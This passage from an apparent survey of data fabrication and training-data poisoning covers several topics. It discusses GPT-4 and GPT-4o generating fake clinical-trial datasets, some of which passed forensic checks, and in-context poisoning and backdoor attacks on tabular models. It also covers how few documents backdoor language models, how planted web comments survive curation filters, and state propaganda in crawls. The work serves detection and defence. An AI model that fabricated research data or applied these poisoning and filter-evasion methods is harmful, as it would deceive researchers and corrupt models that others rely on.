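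A correlation can also be too strong. If a fabricator calculated each weight from the height and added very little noise, r might be 0.99, which is 21 standard errors above the reference. But an analyst has to choose the reference carefully, because height and weight are much more closely related in a table that includes children than in a table of adults.

Randomised trials can be checked without outside data. Chance decides who receives which treatment, so before treatment the groups should differ by about as much as chance predicts. The Carlisle method tests whether they do. According to *Artificial intelligence to enhance research integrity in evidence-based medicine*, a strict version applied to 5,087 trials flagged about 1.6% of the unretracted ones.

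### Logical rules and classifiers

Some relations follow from what the columns mean; for example, an age has to fit the date of birth. A program can count the rows that break each rule. Genuine tables contain typing errors, so a few violations are normal, and a large handwritten register with none may be suspiciously clean. The main difficulty is that somebody who knows what the columns mean has to write the rules.

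A classifier can find differences that the analyst didn't think to specify. The analyst mixes equal numbers of suspect and reference rows, trains a classifier on part of the mixture to tell them apart, and tests it on the rest. If both sets of rows come from the same source, its accuracy should be close to 50%. With 400 test rows, the standard error is 0.5/√400, or 2.5 percentage points, so an accuracy of 60% is four standard errors above chance.

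This test can detect a missing correlation, a broken rule or an unusual digit, but it can also detect many harmless differences. Two genuine hospital tables may differ because one hospital treats older patients or records weight in pounds. High accuracy therefore shows only that the tables differ. Low accuracy doesn't prove that a table is genuine, because rows copied from the reference table would look the same as the originals.

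### The clinical dataset that GPT-4 fabricated

In November 2023, an Italian group led by the ophthalmologist Giuseppe Giannaccare published a test of whether GPT-4, with a tool for running statistical analyses, could invent a clinical trial. The invented trial had 160 male and 140 female patients with keratoconus, a disease that thins the cornea, according to Pesquisa FAPESP's *Study shows potential for ChatGPT to fabricate and defraud clinical trial results* (2024).

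The researchers asked GPT-4 for data showing that one type of corneal transplant worked better than another, and it produced them. A real 2010 trial with 77 participants had found similar results for both operations for up to two years. Giannaccare said the fake data were hard to recognise without a close look.

The journal *Nature* asked Jack Wilkinson, a biostatistician at the University of Manchester, and his colleague Zewen Lu to examine the dataset. They found three main problems:

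- Many patients' names did not fit their recorded sex.
- Eye measurements before and after surgery had no correlation.
- Too many ages ended in 7 or 8.

Only the ages could have failed a test on a single column. The names, the recorded sexes and the two sets of eye measurements might each look normal on their own.

A scientist who later worked with the Italian group did a second check. His blog post, *Can ChatGPT generate a RCT dataset that isn’t recognized by forensic experts?*, lists further flaws. The table had no missing values, which he considered impossible in a real trial. Some operations fell on weekends, when surgeons don't normally schedule this kind of surgery. Many patients were exactly 17 years old.

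He disagreed with Wilkinson and Lu on one point: he did not expect a strong correlation between vision before and after surgery. A transplant replaces diseased tissue, so the earlier measurement might not predict the later one well. Settling this would require data from real patients who had the same operations. Without that data, a weak correlation is less convincing evidence than a man's name on a row marked female.

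In *AI’s data fakery is ‘scary’, but the problem is already huge*, Taloni, the Italian study's first author, told Hanson that the group had used only a simple prompt and that a determined fabricator could correct flaws with further prompts. Wilkinson was less worried, because every GPT dataset he had examined by then would have failed even modest scrutiny and he thought most fabricators didn't know enough to ask for a better one.

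### A second attempt with better instructions

Members of the same group tested Taloni's prediction a year later. Taloni, Coco and colleagues (2025), in *Exploring Detection Methods for Synthetic Medical Datasets Created With a Large Language Model*, had GPT-4o produce 12 datasets for three fictional eye studies. They applied 304 tests and found 103 signs of fabrication, or 33.9%. The most common signs were:

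| Sign of fabrication | Number |
|---|---|
| Patient's name did not fit the recorded gender | 12 |
| First visits on weekends | 12 |
| Very weak correlations between study variables | 12 |
| Errors in calculating ages | 9 |
| Repetitive last digits | 7 |
| Suspicious shape of a distribution | 6 |
| Lack of uniformity | 4 |

At least 33 of the 103 signs concerned relations between columns, while seven concerned last digits. The 33 is the sum of the first, third and fourth rows of the table.

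The researchers then gave a custom version of the model detailed instructions based on these results, and it produced 12 new datasets. This time only 14 of 304 tests (4.6%) found a problem, and four datasets passed as authentic. If each test wrongly flagged genuine data 5% of the time, 304 tests would yield about 15 false alarms. By this rough comparison, the new datasets had no more signs of fabrication than real ones might. However, a genuine trial would almost never fail some of the checks, such as the one for names, so the total alone doesn't show that the datasets were realistic.

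When Taloni and colleagues wrote the instructions, they knew which tests the first datasets had failed. Tests that a fabricator doesn't know about may still work better. But GPT-4o dates from 2024, and newer models may need less help.

### Filters for table corpora

Clinical investigators can spend days on one table, but a corpus like T4 has about 4 million. Gardner and colleagues filtered T4 with general rules for removing tables, columns and rows:

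| Level | What the filters remove |
|---|---|
| Table | Non-English tables, tables with too few rows or columns, tables whose cells are all of one type, likely parsing errors, tables with many unnamed columns, personal contact details or code |
| Column | Columns with a single value, many missing values, numeric or very long names, or non-English text |
| Row | Duplicate rows and rows with many missing values, contact details, code or an opening square bracket |

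These rules select tables that are useful for prediction but don't check whether the observations are real. GPT-4's fake trial would probably have passed most of them. It had 300 rows (the minimum is 64), a mixture of data types and no missing values. Rules against missing values may even favour invented tables slightly, because real patients miss appointments, which leaves gaps in the data. Removing duplicate rows also erases evidence of copying, just as removing duplicate documents does.

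Adding a test for fabrication would create many false alarms. At a false positive rate of 1%, it would flag about 40,000 genuine tables in T4. If 400 tables were fabricated and the test detected 90% of them, its precision would be 0.9%.

Testing relations between columns makes this worse because the number of pairs grows quickly, reaching 66 for a table with 12 columns. If an analyst tested each of those pairs at the 1% level and the tests were independent, about 48% of genuine tables would fail at least one. The Bonferroni correction would reduce these false alarms but increase misses. Most pairs also have no reference correlation, since a web table may give little indication of who measured what.

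### Synthetic tables as training data

TabPFN and TabICL are table models that receive a set of rows with known labels, called the context, and predict the label of a new row without further training. Their developers pretrain them mostly or entirely on synthetic tables. To make each table, a program draws a new random network of causes and effects, calculates each column from the columns that influence it, and adds noise.

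The synthetic tables are meant to teach the model how to infer a label from examples. The model doesn't need to learn facts such as whether rain is common in March, because the context provides information about the current table. No one presents the synthetic rows as observations, so they are not fabricated records. A test for artificial data would flag the whole corpus without revealing a problem. To protect such a corpus, developers would have to check the program that generates the tables and the files it produces.

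Invented tables are a greater concern for TABULA-8B, the language model that Gardner and colleagues trained on T4. It reads column names and values as text. Even without example rows, its accuracy on unseen tables was more than 15 percentage points above random guessing, so it must use knowledge from its training data. False relations in that data could lead it to learn something false about the world.

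### Poisoned rows in the context

Recent attacks on TabPFN and TabICL change the data the models receive at prediction time. In *Targeted In-Context Poisoning of Tabular Foundation Models*, Alparslan (2026) added a copy of the row to be predicted to the context, but with the wrong label. On average over 30 datasets, one copy reversed 53% of TabICL's correct predictions and 65% of TabPFN's. Three copies reversed 94% and 97%. Copies with the correct label had almost no such effect, which shows that the false label caused the errors.

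Performance on other rows barely changed, so monitoring only overall accuracy would probably miss the attack. A search for exact duplicates of the row to be predicted found every planted copy. It also flagged 2% of ordinary rows, because some of the datasets contained genuine duplicates. If one prediction in 10,000 were under attack, only about one flag in 200 would be correct. Alparslan notes that the search would miss a planted row that only resembled the target.

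Genuine duplicates also gave some protection. For 17 of the rows to be predicted, the context already contained at least one genuine copy with the correct label, and a single false copy never reversed the prediction. Removing duplicates from the context beforehand could take away this protection.

Nassiri and colleagues planted backdoors in contexts of 2,000 rows of network traffic. With ten poisoned rows, TabPFN-2.5 classified 96% of the malicious rows that contained the trigger as harmless on one dataset and 100% on the other. TabICL did so for 99.7% on both datasets. Even when the researchers poisoned 20% of the context for the first dataset, both models classified more than 99.8% of clean rows correctly.

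They didn't test a defence, but their main trigger set several columns to ten standard deviations above the mean, which a simple outlier search should find. Favouring genuine, correctly labelled rows close to the other class caused no consistent loss of accuracy, so selecting real rows this way did far less harm than planting false ones.

Attacks on overall performance had smaller effects. In *A Mechanistic Study of Tabular Foundation Models* (2026), the most damaging false-label attack reduced TabPFN's average score from 0.854 to 0.828. The score of XGBoost, a standard method that combines many decision trees, fell from 0.828 to 0.782. In *On the Robustness of Tabular Foundation Models*, Djilani (2025) studied changes to the row to be predicted and used altered context rows as a defence.

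All four studies leave the pretraining tables unchanged. Alparslan's duplicate search requires knowing which row the model is about to predict, but someone checking a pretraining corpus doesn't know which predictions an attacker wants to change. Gardner and colleagues judged their filters by how useful the remaining tables were for training. They didn't plant fabricated tables to measure how many the filters would catch. The survey and clinical tests are therefore largely untried on table corpora, and their recall there is unknown.

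## How few planted records a test can find

How sensitive a test must be depends on how many poisoned records it takes to change a model. If an attack needed a million, a test could miss thousands without much harm. Experiments on text corpora suggest that far fewer can be enough.

### How many documents a backdoor needs

Souly and colleagues pretrained language models with 600 million, 2 billion, 7 billion and 13 billion parameters. They trained each size on about 20 tokens per parameter, a ratio that earlier research had found to be efficient, so the largest models were trained on 260 billion tokens. They also trained the two smaller sizes on half and double their usual number of tokens. For each of these eight combinations of model size and token count, the researchers added 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents at random positions. They ran each of the 24 set-ups three times, producing 72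 models.

The poisoned documents taught the models to write gibberish after a trigger. The researchers had each model continue 300 passages with and without the trigger, and compared the perplexity of the continuations. An increase of more than 50 with the trigger meant that the text had visibly broken down. With 250 poisoned documents, the increase was above 200 at every model size by the end of training, but the backdoor failed with 100.

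The 250 documents contain about 420,000 tokens, which is 0.0035% of the smallest model's training data and 0.00016% of the largest model's. If success depended on the share of poisoned data, the largest model would have needed about 20 times as many poisoned documents as the smallest.

The number of poisoned examples also mattered more than their share of the training data in two other settings. In further pretraining of an existing model with 6.9 billion parameters, the backdoor made the model switch from English to German. In fine-tuning, GPT-3.5 Turbo learned the same switch from 50 to 90 poisoned examples, whether the training set had 1,000, 10,000 or 100,000 examples.

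These are simple behaviours, and none of the pretrained models was a production system. Later training on 2,000 examples of correct behaviour almost eliminated the language switch in the 6.9-billion-parameter model. Anthropic says it is unclear whether the pattern holds for larger models or more harmful behaviours.

Later studies of other behaviours disagree about how much the share of poisoned records matters. In *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning* (Hu, Hu and colleagues, 2026), 250 documents failed to teach an agent the planted behaviour at any of three model sizes, though each setting had only one run. *Phantom Transfer* planted hidden preferences through fine-tuning data and found that 2,000 poisoned examples out of 5,000 worked as well as 4,000 out of 10,000. *Homeopathic Learning* (Clarke, Dubiński and colleagues, 2026) found cases where adding clean examples strengthened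 the poison's effect.

Halder, Dey and Pehlevan (2026), in *A Solvable Theory of Pre-Training Data Poisoning*, measured general damage rather than backdoors and found that the loss of quality on clean text grew as a power of the poisoned share. For backdoors, Pallakonda, Hindsbo and colleagues (2026), in *SilentCall*, varied the numbers of poisoned and clean examples separately in 161 fine-tuning runs. They found that the number of poisoned examples, rather than their share, determined whether a backdoor took hold, and none did with fewer than 750.

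The number of documents an attacker needs varies by behaviour, but 250 is a useful planning figure because a defender has to prepare for the behaviours that need the fewest. The calculations below use 250 bad records in a corpus of a billion. At 1,000 tokens per record, that corpus would be about four times as large as the largest one in the experiment, so the calculations assume that the number needed stays constant as the corpus grows somewhat beyond the tested range.

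### One bad record in four million

A test with a false positive rate of 1% flags ten million clean records in this corpus. Even if it finds all 250 bad records, only one flagged record in 40,000 is bad. The table shows how precision improves as the false positive rate falls, assuming perfect recall.

| False positive rate | Clean records flagged | Precision |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 10 million | 0.0025% |
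| 1 in 10,000 | 100,000 | 0.25% |
| 1 in a million | 1,000 | 20% |
| 2.5 in ten million | 250 | 50% |
| 1 in 100 million | 10 | 96% |

False alarms equal hits when the false positive rate is 2.5 in ten million. SAGE, the image method that compares records with verified examples, had a false positive rate of 0.6% to 1%, at least 24,000 times as high. Souly and colleagues also warn that searching for anomalies may give false positives because real data contain so many anomalies.

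Reading ten million flagged pages at one minute each would take more than 80 years of full-time work. Deleting them unread would remove only 1% of the corpus, far less than deduplication usually does. That may still be a problem if the deleted pages are mainly technical or in rare languages.

Deletion works only if recall is high enough. In the gibberish experiment, removing 150 of the 250 documents, a recall of 60%, would have left 100, which was too few for the backdoor. If somebody planted 2,500 documents, leaving only 100 would require a recall of 96%. Hu and colleagues conclude that filters need near-perfect recall.

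Another way to reduce false alarms is to flag a record only if several tests agree. Suppose each test has 80% recall and a 1% false positive rate, and their errors are independent. If three tests had to agree, they would flag 128 bad records and 1,000 clean ones. Four would flag 102 bad records and 10 clean ones, a precision of 91%.

In practice, the errors are not independent. A list of spare parts can have high perplexity, an unusual embedding and many repeated phrases. If one clean record in 100,000 is odd enough to fail every test of this kind, 10,000 false alarms will remain however many such tests the analyst adds.

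### The detection boundary

An analyst may be able to tell that a corpus contains bad records without being able to identify them. One way is to count the high scores and check whether there are more than clean data should produce. Donoho and Jin (2004), in *Higher Criticism for Detecting Sparse Heterogeneous Mixtures*, studied how small a group can be, and how faint its signal, before even this kind of detection becomes impossible.

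In an idealised case, a share ε of the n records is bad, and each record gets an independent score, measured in standard deviations above the clean average. Clean scores follow a normal distribution, and bad scores follow the same distribution shifted up by μ.

The average score can't reveal bad records this rare. With 250 in a billion and a shift of 3, the average would rise by 0.00000075, but its standard error is about 0.00003. Looking only at high scores isn't enough by itself, because 1.35 million clean records would score above 3, along with about 125 bad ones.

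To state the limit, write the share and the shift in terms of n:

ε = n^(−β) and μ = √(2r ln n).

A larger β means rarer bad records, and a larger r means a bigger shift. Detection becomes possible when r exceeds

- β − ½, if β is between ½ and ¾
- (1 − √(1 − β))², if β is between ¾ and 1.

As n grows, the best test's chance of error falls to zero above this boundary, but below it the test becomes no better than guessing. *Statistical Limits of Sparse Mixture Detection* (2021) calls the boundary the Ingster–Donoho–Jin boundary and credits Ingster with deriving it first.

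For 250 bad records in a billion, ε is 1 in 4 million and ln n is 20.72. So

β = log₁₀(4,000,000) / log₁₀(1,000,000,000) = 6.602 / 9 = 0.734

r = 0.734 − 0.5 = 0.234

μ = √(2 × 0.234 × 20.72) = 3.1.

The bad records must therefore score about 3.1 standard deviations above the clean ones, on average, before anyone can detect their presence.

Picking them out individually requires a larger shift. At a score of μ, the distribution of bad scores is e^(μ²/2) times as high as the distribution of clean scores. But there are 4 million clean records for every bad one, so a record with that score is equally likely to be bad or clean when

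e^(μ²/2) = 4,000,000, which gives μ = √(2 × 15.2) = 5.5.

With a shift of 5.5, a cutoff at the same value would flag about 125 bad records and 19 clean ones.

The same formulas give the required shifts for other numbers of bad records in a billion:

| Bad records | Shift to detect their presence | Shift to pick them out |
|---|---|---|
| 25 | 3.9 | 5.9 |
| 250 | 3.1 | 5.5 |
| 2,500 | 2.3 | 5.1 |
| 25,000 | 0.7 | 4.6 |

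A larger group of planted records is much easier to detect, but the individual records in it are not much easier to identify. An analyst might learn that a corpus contains 25,000 planted records and still have no practical way to remove them.

### Counting high scores

The formula doesn't specify a cutoff, and the best one depends on ε and μ, which the analyst doesn't know. Donoho and Jin solved this with a statistic called higher criticism, based on an idea from John Tukey. In Tukey's story, a young psychologist is proud that 11 of 250 tests were significant at the 5% level, but chance alone would produce 12.5 on average.

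Higher criticism makes this comparison at many cutoffs. For each one, it counts the scores above the cutoff, subtracts the number expected in clean data and divides by the standard error. The statistic is the largest result over all cutoffs. Donoho and Jin proved that, as n grows, the test detects bad records everywhere above the boundary. It does not require the number of bad records or the size of the shift in their scores to be known.

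A billion records are too few for this result to hold exactly. In clean data, the statistic is roughly √(2 ln ln n), or 2.5 for a billion records. At a shift of 3.1, the 250 bad records would add less than half a standard error to the count above any cutoff, so the analyst would almost certainly miss them. At a shift of 4, about six bad records and one clean record should score above 6. A practical search would therefore need a shift closer to 4 than to 3.1.

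### Real scores

Scores from real corpora rarely follow a normal distribution. They usually have heavier tails, so extreme values are more common. With normal scores, a cutoff of 5.0 standard deviations gives a false positive rate of 2.5 in ten million. With a Laplace distribution, which has heavier tails, the cutoff would have to be 10.3 standard deviations to give the same rate.

Donoho and Jin found that higher criticism also works for a range of other distributions, but the analyst still has to know how often clean records get extreme scores. The bad scores may also be more or less spread out than the clean ones, and *Higher Criticism for Large-Scale Inference, Especially for Rare and Weak Effects* (2014) reports that this difference in spread has a surprisingly large effect on what a test can detect.

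In the idealised case, 287 clean records score above 5, and 250 bad records with a shift of 4 add 40 more. If the analyst underestimates the clean count by 14%, the error is as large as the signal. An estimate based on a reference corpus from a different year or with a different mix of websites could easily be that far off.

Pages from the same template tend to get similar scores, so real scores are not independent. If the clean scores were independent, the expected count of 287 would have a standard error of 17, and 40 extra records would be 2.4 standard errors. If clean pages instead come in groups of 100 with identical scores, the expected count stays the same but the standard error rises to about 170. The 40 extra records are then only about a quarter of a standard error, too few to detect.

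Dependence can help the defender if the bad records have something in common. Suppose all 250 come from one website with no other pages, and a test has only 10% recall and a 1% false positive rate. It would flag about 25 pages on that site, compared with 2 or 3 on a clean site of the same size. If errors on clean pages were independent, the chance of 25 or more flags on a clean site would be about 2 × 10⁻¹⁷. Errors may not be independent, so a clean site full of spare-parts lists could still have hundreds of flags. But a person could check one page from each suspicious site instead of millions of pages.

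### Seeding known records

All these calculations need an estimate of recall, which researchers usually get by inserting known records, called seeds. The person running the test shouldn't know where the seeds are, and the developer has to remove them all before training.

If the test has recall R and finds each seed independently, the chance that it finds all s seeds is Rˢ. For 300 seeds and a recall of 99%, this is 0.99³⁰⁰, or 4.9%. So if the test finds all 300, the analyst can say with 95% confidence that its recall on such records is at least 99%. With only 30 seeds, all found, the analyst can say only that recall is at least 90%. By the rule of three, a test that finds all s seeds has a miss rate of at most about 3/s, with 95% confidence.

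By the same rule, a very low false positive rate is hard to verify. Establishing a rate of at most 2.5 in ten million would require running the test on 12 million known clean records without a false alarm.

The calculation applies only to records like the seeds. Suppose half of the 250 real poisoned records resemble the seeds, and the test finds 99% of them. The other half are fluent texts that share no wording, and the test finds 5% of those. It would find about 130 records, a recall of 52%. But an analyst who assumed 99% recall for all poisoned records would divide 130 by 0.99 and conclude that there had been only 131. The test would miss about 120 records, more than the 100 that failed to poison the model in the gibberish experiment.

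More seeds of the same kind would narrow the uncertainty around the wrong figure without revealing this error. The word-frequency filter in *Phantom Transfer* worked far better on a conventional poison than on a hidden one, so seeding with the conventional poison alone would have greatly overstated the filter's recall on the hidden one. Analysts should therefore use several kinds of seed and report recall for each, because an average depends on how many of each kind they chose to insert.

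### Capture-recapture

Another method uses two detectors and needs no seeds. Biologists use the same idea to count the fish in a lake. They catch some, mark and release them, and later take a second catch. The share of the second catch that is marked estimates the share of the lake's fish that they caught the first time.

For a corpus, suppose detector A finds a bad records, detector B finds b, and m of these are the same. If the detectors work independently, m/b estimates A's recall, and the total number of bad records is about

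N = ab / m.

Suppose detector A finds 150 bad records, detector B finds 125, and 75 are on both lists. The estimated total is 150 × 125 / 75 = 250. Together, the detectors have found 200 different bad records, so about 50 remain.

People first have to check the flagged records, because false alarms on either detector's list would distort the estimate. The estimate is also unstable when both detectors have low recall. If each finds 25 records, an overlap of three gives an estimated total of 208, while an overlap of one gives 625.

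A shared blind spot is a more serious problem. Suppose neither detector can find 100 of the 250 bad records. Of the other 150, A finds 120, B finds 105, and both find 84. The formula gives an estimate of 120 × 105 / 84 = 150 bad records in total. The detectors have found 141 different records, so the analyst would conclude that they have caught 94% and missed nine, when they have actually caught 56% and missed 109.

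A partial blind spot also makes the estimate too low. If 250 records are planted and each detector finds 90% of the easier half and 10% of the harder half, each finds 125, and they share about 102. The estimate is then about 150. The overlap is large because the same records are easy for both detectors, but it looks like evidence that both have found most of the planted records.

Two tests of wording are especially likely to miss the same records, since fluent, varied text can pass both a repetition filter and a perplexity filter. Pairing a test of wording with one based on websites and crawl dates should reduce this overlap, but it can also make the formula's total too high instead of too low. If one detector mainly finds gibberish and the other mainly finds fluent pages from a single site, few records will be on both lists, which raises the total.

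## Planted text in a full curation pipeline

The calculations in the previous section assume that all 250 planted records are in the corpus when the tests run. To reach the corpus, a web page has to pass through a crawler, a text extractor and a series of filters, and many pages don't. In *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda*, Graf, Hajishirzi and colleagues (2026) estimated how much planted text would get through. Their analysis, HalfLife, focused mainly on reader comments, which let people add text to pages they don't own.

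### From comment section to corpus

Graf and colleagues replaced real comments with planted ones in archived pages from a December 2025 crawl, so they put nothing on the live web. The planted comments were questions with answers and averaged 37.5 words. The pages then went through the open tools that the Allen Institute for AI used to build Dolma 3, the corpus described in *Olmo 3*.

The last column of the table shows how many pages would remain from a million crawled pages.

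| Stage | Share that passes | Pages left from a million |
|---|---|---|
| Page has comments | 3.4% | 34,000 |
| Extracted text includes the planted comment | 71.9% | 24,400 |
| Page passes the heuristic filters | 28.8% | 7,040 |
| Page passes the language filters | 40.4% | 2,840 |
| Page passes the quality filter | 47.1% | 1,340 |

The heuristic filters are rules about blocked addresses, length, symbols and repetition. The language filters keep a page if a classifier gives it a more than 65% probability of being English and it contains at least two common English words. The quality filter is a classifier with a different threshold for each topic. Together, these filters pass 5.5% of the pages, which makes the overall rate 0.13%, although the paper's introduction gives 0.15%. Removing duplicate documents made no difference.

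The 3.4% is the least certain figure. It comes from a scan of 181,857 pages, but an appendix lists 372,883 pages with comments in 100 files from the same crawl, and the two counts are hard to reconcile. The 3.4% also includes pages with comments where a stranger couldn't post. In the appendix, only 23% of the pages with comments accept them without an account. If that share applied to the scanned pages, the overall rate for comments posted without an account would be about 0.03%.

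Graf and colleagues point out that 0.13% is more than Wikipedia's share of Dolma 3, which is 0.067% of documents. But 0.13% is a share of crawled pages, not of the finished corpus, and to reach it someone would have to plant a comment on every page that has comments.

At that rate, getting 250 comments into the corpus would require about 190,000 attempts. But Souly and colleagues' 250 poisoned documents averaged about 1,700 tokens each. A comment of 37 or 38 words has about 50 tokens, so 250 comments would contain only about 3% as much poisoned text. Neither study tested whether that little text is enough to poison a model.

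### Planted and natural comments

Pages with their natural comments passed the filters 7.2% of the time, compared with 5.5% for pages with planted ones. Graf and colleagues do not consider the difference significant. As a test for poison, the filters would have a recall of 94.5% and a false positive rate of 92.8%. If 1% of the pages with comments contained planted text before filtering, about 0.8% would afterwards.

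The filters hardly distinguish the two because they score whole documents for quality. A short comment has little effect on the score of a whole page, as in the perplexity examples, so whether it gets into the corpus depends mostly on the article above it. The language filters remove about 60% of the pages that reach them, and they reject a page in Portuguese regardless of its comments. Graf and colleagues also tried to improve the planted comments over several rounds, using feedback from the filters, but the survival rate did not rise significantly.

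The losses do force a campaign to reach many more pages. They don't make the surviving poison any easier to find.

### Advertisements

Outsiders can also put text on other people's pages through advertisements, but Graf and colleagues found that the advertisements don't get into the extracted text. Common Crawl saves a page as the server sends it, without running the scripts that fetch the advertisements. Of more than a million advertising slots on 330,567 archived pages, 92.9% were empty placeholders, and none contained a text advertisement.

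Some crawlers do run the scripts, so the researchers loaded 10,000 of the pages in a browser. About 76% of the slots now held a frame from another website, whose contents the extractor cannot read. Another 5.6% contained text, but it was suggested search topics and stray code, none of it written by an advertiser. The study covered only advertisements that networks place automatically, not sponsored articles that a site publishes itself.

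### Rewriting the corpus

Some developers have a language model rewrite web pages to improve the prose before training on them. This rewriting can also act as a filter. Graf and colleagues planted four kinds of poison in pages that had passed the quality filter, then had GPT-4o-mini paraphrase each paragraph in the style of Wikipedia.

| What the poison contained | Documents | Still present after rewriting |
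|---|---|---|
| Random characters after a trigger | 257 | 1.2% |
| A question repeated word for word after a trigger | 310 | 1.0% |
| Unsafe answers after a trigger | 300 | Trigger 6.7%, answer 70.0% |
| Claims that one company or product is better than another | 300 | 65.3% |

If 250 documents with planted gibberish and 250 with a planted false claim were rewritten, about three would still contain the gibberish and about 163 would still contain the claim. A good paraphrase keeps the meaning of the text, including a fluent false claim. Rewriting therefore mostly removes poison that a perplexity or repetition test could also have found.

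Rewriting may also make the remaining poison harder to find. If 163 pages repeat a claim in the same words, a phrase count can reveal them, but after rewriting, each page may word the claim differently. Tests that compare wording would be safer to run on the original text.

### The effect on trained models

Graf and colleagues tested whether comments like these can influence a model. They pretrained models with 65 million to 1.3 billion parameters on web text from Dolma 3, mixed with text that favoured one company over a rival, such as Citroën over Renault. They measured how often each model preferred a statement favouring that company to the same statement with the names swapped.

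The largest model did so 52.5% of the time after clean training. The figure rose to 63.7% when planted text made up 0.001% of the tokens, and to 71.5% when it made up 0.1%.

Instruction tuning, which teaches a model to answer requests, removed much of this effect, especially in larger models. At the 0.1% rate, the smallest model's shift fell from 18.6 percentage points to 7.4, and the largest model's from 19.0 to 2.6. When the planted text had no labels marking the question and answer, instruction tuning removed the largest model's shift entirely. The experiment used only three pairs of companies, so differences of two or three points may be noise.

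Even the lowest rate, 0.001%, requires roughly 10,000 comments for the largest model, which trained on about 52 billion tokens, because 0.001% of that is 520,000 tokens. At HalfLife's overall rate, that many comments would take nearly 8 million attempts. Each experiment also used only 40 different texts, so each text would occur about 260 times, and comparing phrase counts with a reference corpus should find them.

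### Remedies that use the source

Graf and colleagues propose three changes to curation pipelines but tested none of them. The most direct is to have the extractor recognise comments and either remove them or filter them separately from the article. This would end the dilution, because the article's prose would no longer affect the comment's score. But a score based on 37 words is unreliable, and removing the comments from a forum page would remove its content.

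Developers could also give less weight to pages where anyone can post without logging in. But nearly all such pages are harmless, so the rule would reduce the influence of small blogs as well as spammers.

The third proposal is to compare successive crawls of a page and flag the page if new comments have appeared. Honest readers also comment after publication, so a new comment alone is weak evidence. The same claim appearing on thousands of unrelated pages between two crawls would be much stronger evidence. The comparison works only for pages the crawler has fetched at least twice.

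Website owners can help by requiring accounts, limiting how quickly people can post and moderating repetitive comments. About 85% of the appendix's pages with comments use WordPress, so better default settings there could protect many sites. Rerunning the HalfLife simulation with each pipeline change would show how many planted and natural comments the change removes.

### The Pravda network

HalfLife is a simulation, but some real campaigns may already be aimed at training data. The best known is the Pravda network, a group of pro-Kremlin websites. Axios' *Russian disinformation floods AI chatbots, study finds* (2025) puts it at about 150 sites and cites NewsGuard, a company that tracks misinformation, as saying that they copy from Russian state media and pro-Kremlin influencers instead of writing their own articles. DFRLab's *Russia-linked Pravda network cited on Wikipedia, LLMs, and X*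 (2025) reports that the network also relies heavily on machine translation. MinHash could match copies in the same language, but a translation shares almost no n-grams with the original.

The American Sunlight Project, a research group, suggested that the sites are meant to influence language models and called this "LLM grooming". Its researchers describe this only as a "potential intent" in *Russian networks flood the Internet with propaganda, aiming to corrupt AI chatbots*, published in the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists.

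Sadeghi and Blachez (2025), in *A Well-funded Moscow-based Global ‘News’ Network has Infected Western Artificial Intelligence Tools*, report that the network published 3.6 million articles in 2024 and that leading chatbots repeated its false stories 33% of the time. According to The Decoder, NewsGuard's audit tested ten chatbots on 15 false stories.

An academic reply, *LLMs grooming or data voids?*, disputes this reading and criticises NewsGuard for not publishing all its prompts, for using obscure ones, and for counting answers that mentioned a false claim only to flag it as disinformation. The researchers tested four chatbots in Britain and Switzerland with 13 prompts they chose, including five from NewsGuard. Of 416 answers, 21 (5%) supported a false claim and 34 (8%) cited a Pravda site. Most of those 34 also cautioned that the claim was unverified or linked it to disinformation.

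Almost all the citations came in response to prompts about obscure details that mainstream media had not covered. The researchers conclude that the chatbots used Pravda sites because little else was available, a situation known as a data void. Their results are also consistent with deliberate planting, because a planted claim should have the most influence where no other source competes with it. They acknowledge that someone can create a data void on purpose, and that their small, one-day study doesn't support confident generalisations.

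Neither audit can show whether Pravda articles are in training corpora, because the chatbots could search the web and repeat pages they had not trained on.

### Evidence from crawls, corpora and models

DFRLab's *Pravda in the pipeline* (2026) provides more direct evidence by searching Common Crawl for several state-linked sources. It then gave Llama 3.1 405B, an open model from Meta, the beginnings of known articles to see whether the model would complete them. The audit covered the Pravda network, RT (a Russian state broadcaster), Reliable Russian News (a site from a Russian influence operation) and Glassbridge (a network of Chinese public relations firms that distribute state media).

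In *State Media Control Influences Large Language Models*, Waight, Yang and colleagues instead searched a filtered corpus, the Chinese part of the public multilingual corpus CulturaX. They compared its five-word sequences with those in articles that the Chinese state is known to have scripted or curated. The table combines the two studies.

| Material | In a crawl or corpus | In a trained model |
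|---|---|---|
| English Pravda pages | About 40,000 in Common Crawl | Not tested |
| One RT article from 2023 | At least 17 copies in Common Crawl | Completed almost word for word |
| Reliable Russian News | Nearly 10,000 pages in Common Crawl | Not reproduced |
| Glassbridge articles | Empty pages in Common Crawl | Not reproduced |
| Chinese state-coordinated media | 3.1 million documents in CulturaX | Distinctive phrases completed 3–10% of the time |

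The Pravda count had risen from 37 a year earlier. But filtering may remove a page that is in Common Crawl, and Llama 3.1's training data ends in December 2023, before most Pravda articles appeared. DFRLab's claim that training data "has already been compromised" is therefore better supported for RT than for Pravda. Even the RT article that the model completed doesn't show which copy it learned from. A model's failure to reproduce an article is weak evidence that the article was absent from its training data, because models memorise only some of their training text.

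Like the advertisements, the Glassbridge articles failed because scripts load their text and Common Crawl doesn't run scripts. Press releases on the same sites load without scripts, and the model could complete one of them almost word for word.

The evidence for Chinese state media is stronger because CulturaX had already been filtered. Documents matching state media make up 1.64% of its Chinese documents, and up to 24% of those that mention political leaders or institutions. Waight and colleagues also trained an existing 13-billion-parameter model further on such material. After as few as 6,400 documents, nearly 80% of its answers to Chinese prompts were more favourable to the government than the original model's.

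In *The World as Viewed by 136 Countries*, Li, Haider and colleagues (2026) found 118 million state media articles in FineWeb and FineWeb2 by matching web addresses. The count includes public broadcasters such as the BBC, and articles that recur in several crawls. State media made up 0.19% of English pages in 2025, but 17.8% of all pages in Uyghur. A campaign would need far fewer pages to reach a large share of the text in a language with so little other material.

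Among English state media pages, the share from outlets under state editorial control rose from 39% in 2013 to 93% in 2025. Li and colleagues attribute the sharp rise after mid-2024 mainly to independent publishers blocking crawlers. The mix of sources in a corpus can therefore change greatly without anyone planting a page. The state-controlled outlets also publish openly for human readers, so their articles count as planted only if someone meant them for a training corpus.

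### Blocking known sources

At least one developer already filters propaganda by source. *TildeOpen LLM* (Bergmanis, Kronis and colleagues, 2026) describes a model for 34 European languages whose training data excludes the Pravda network and other blocklisted domains. The developers also sorted the remaining Russian documents into 200 topic clusters and removed the clusters with keywords on geopolitics, history, war and LGBT subjects, which made up about 5% of the Russian documents.

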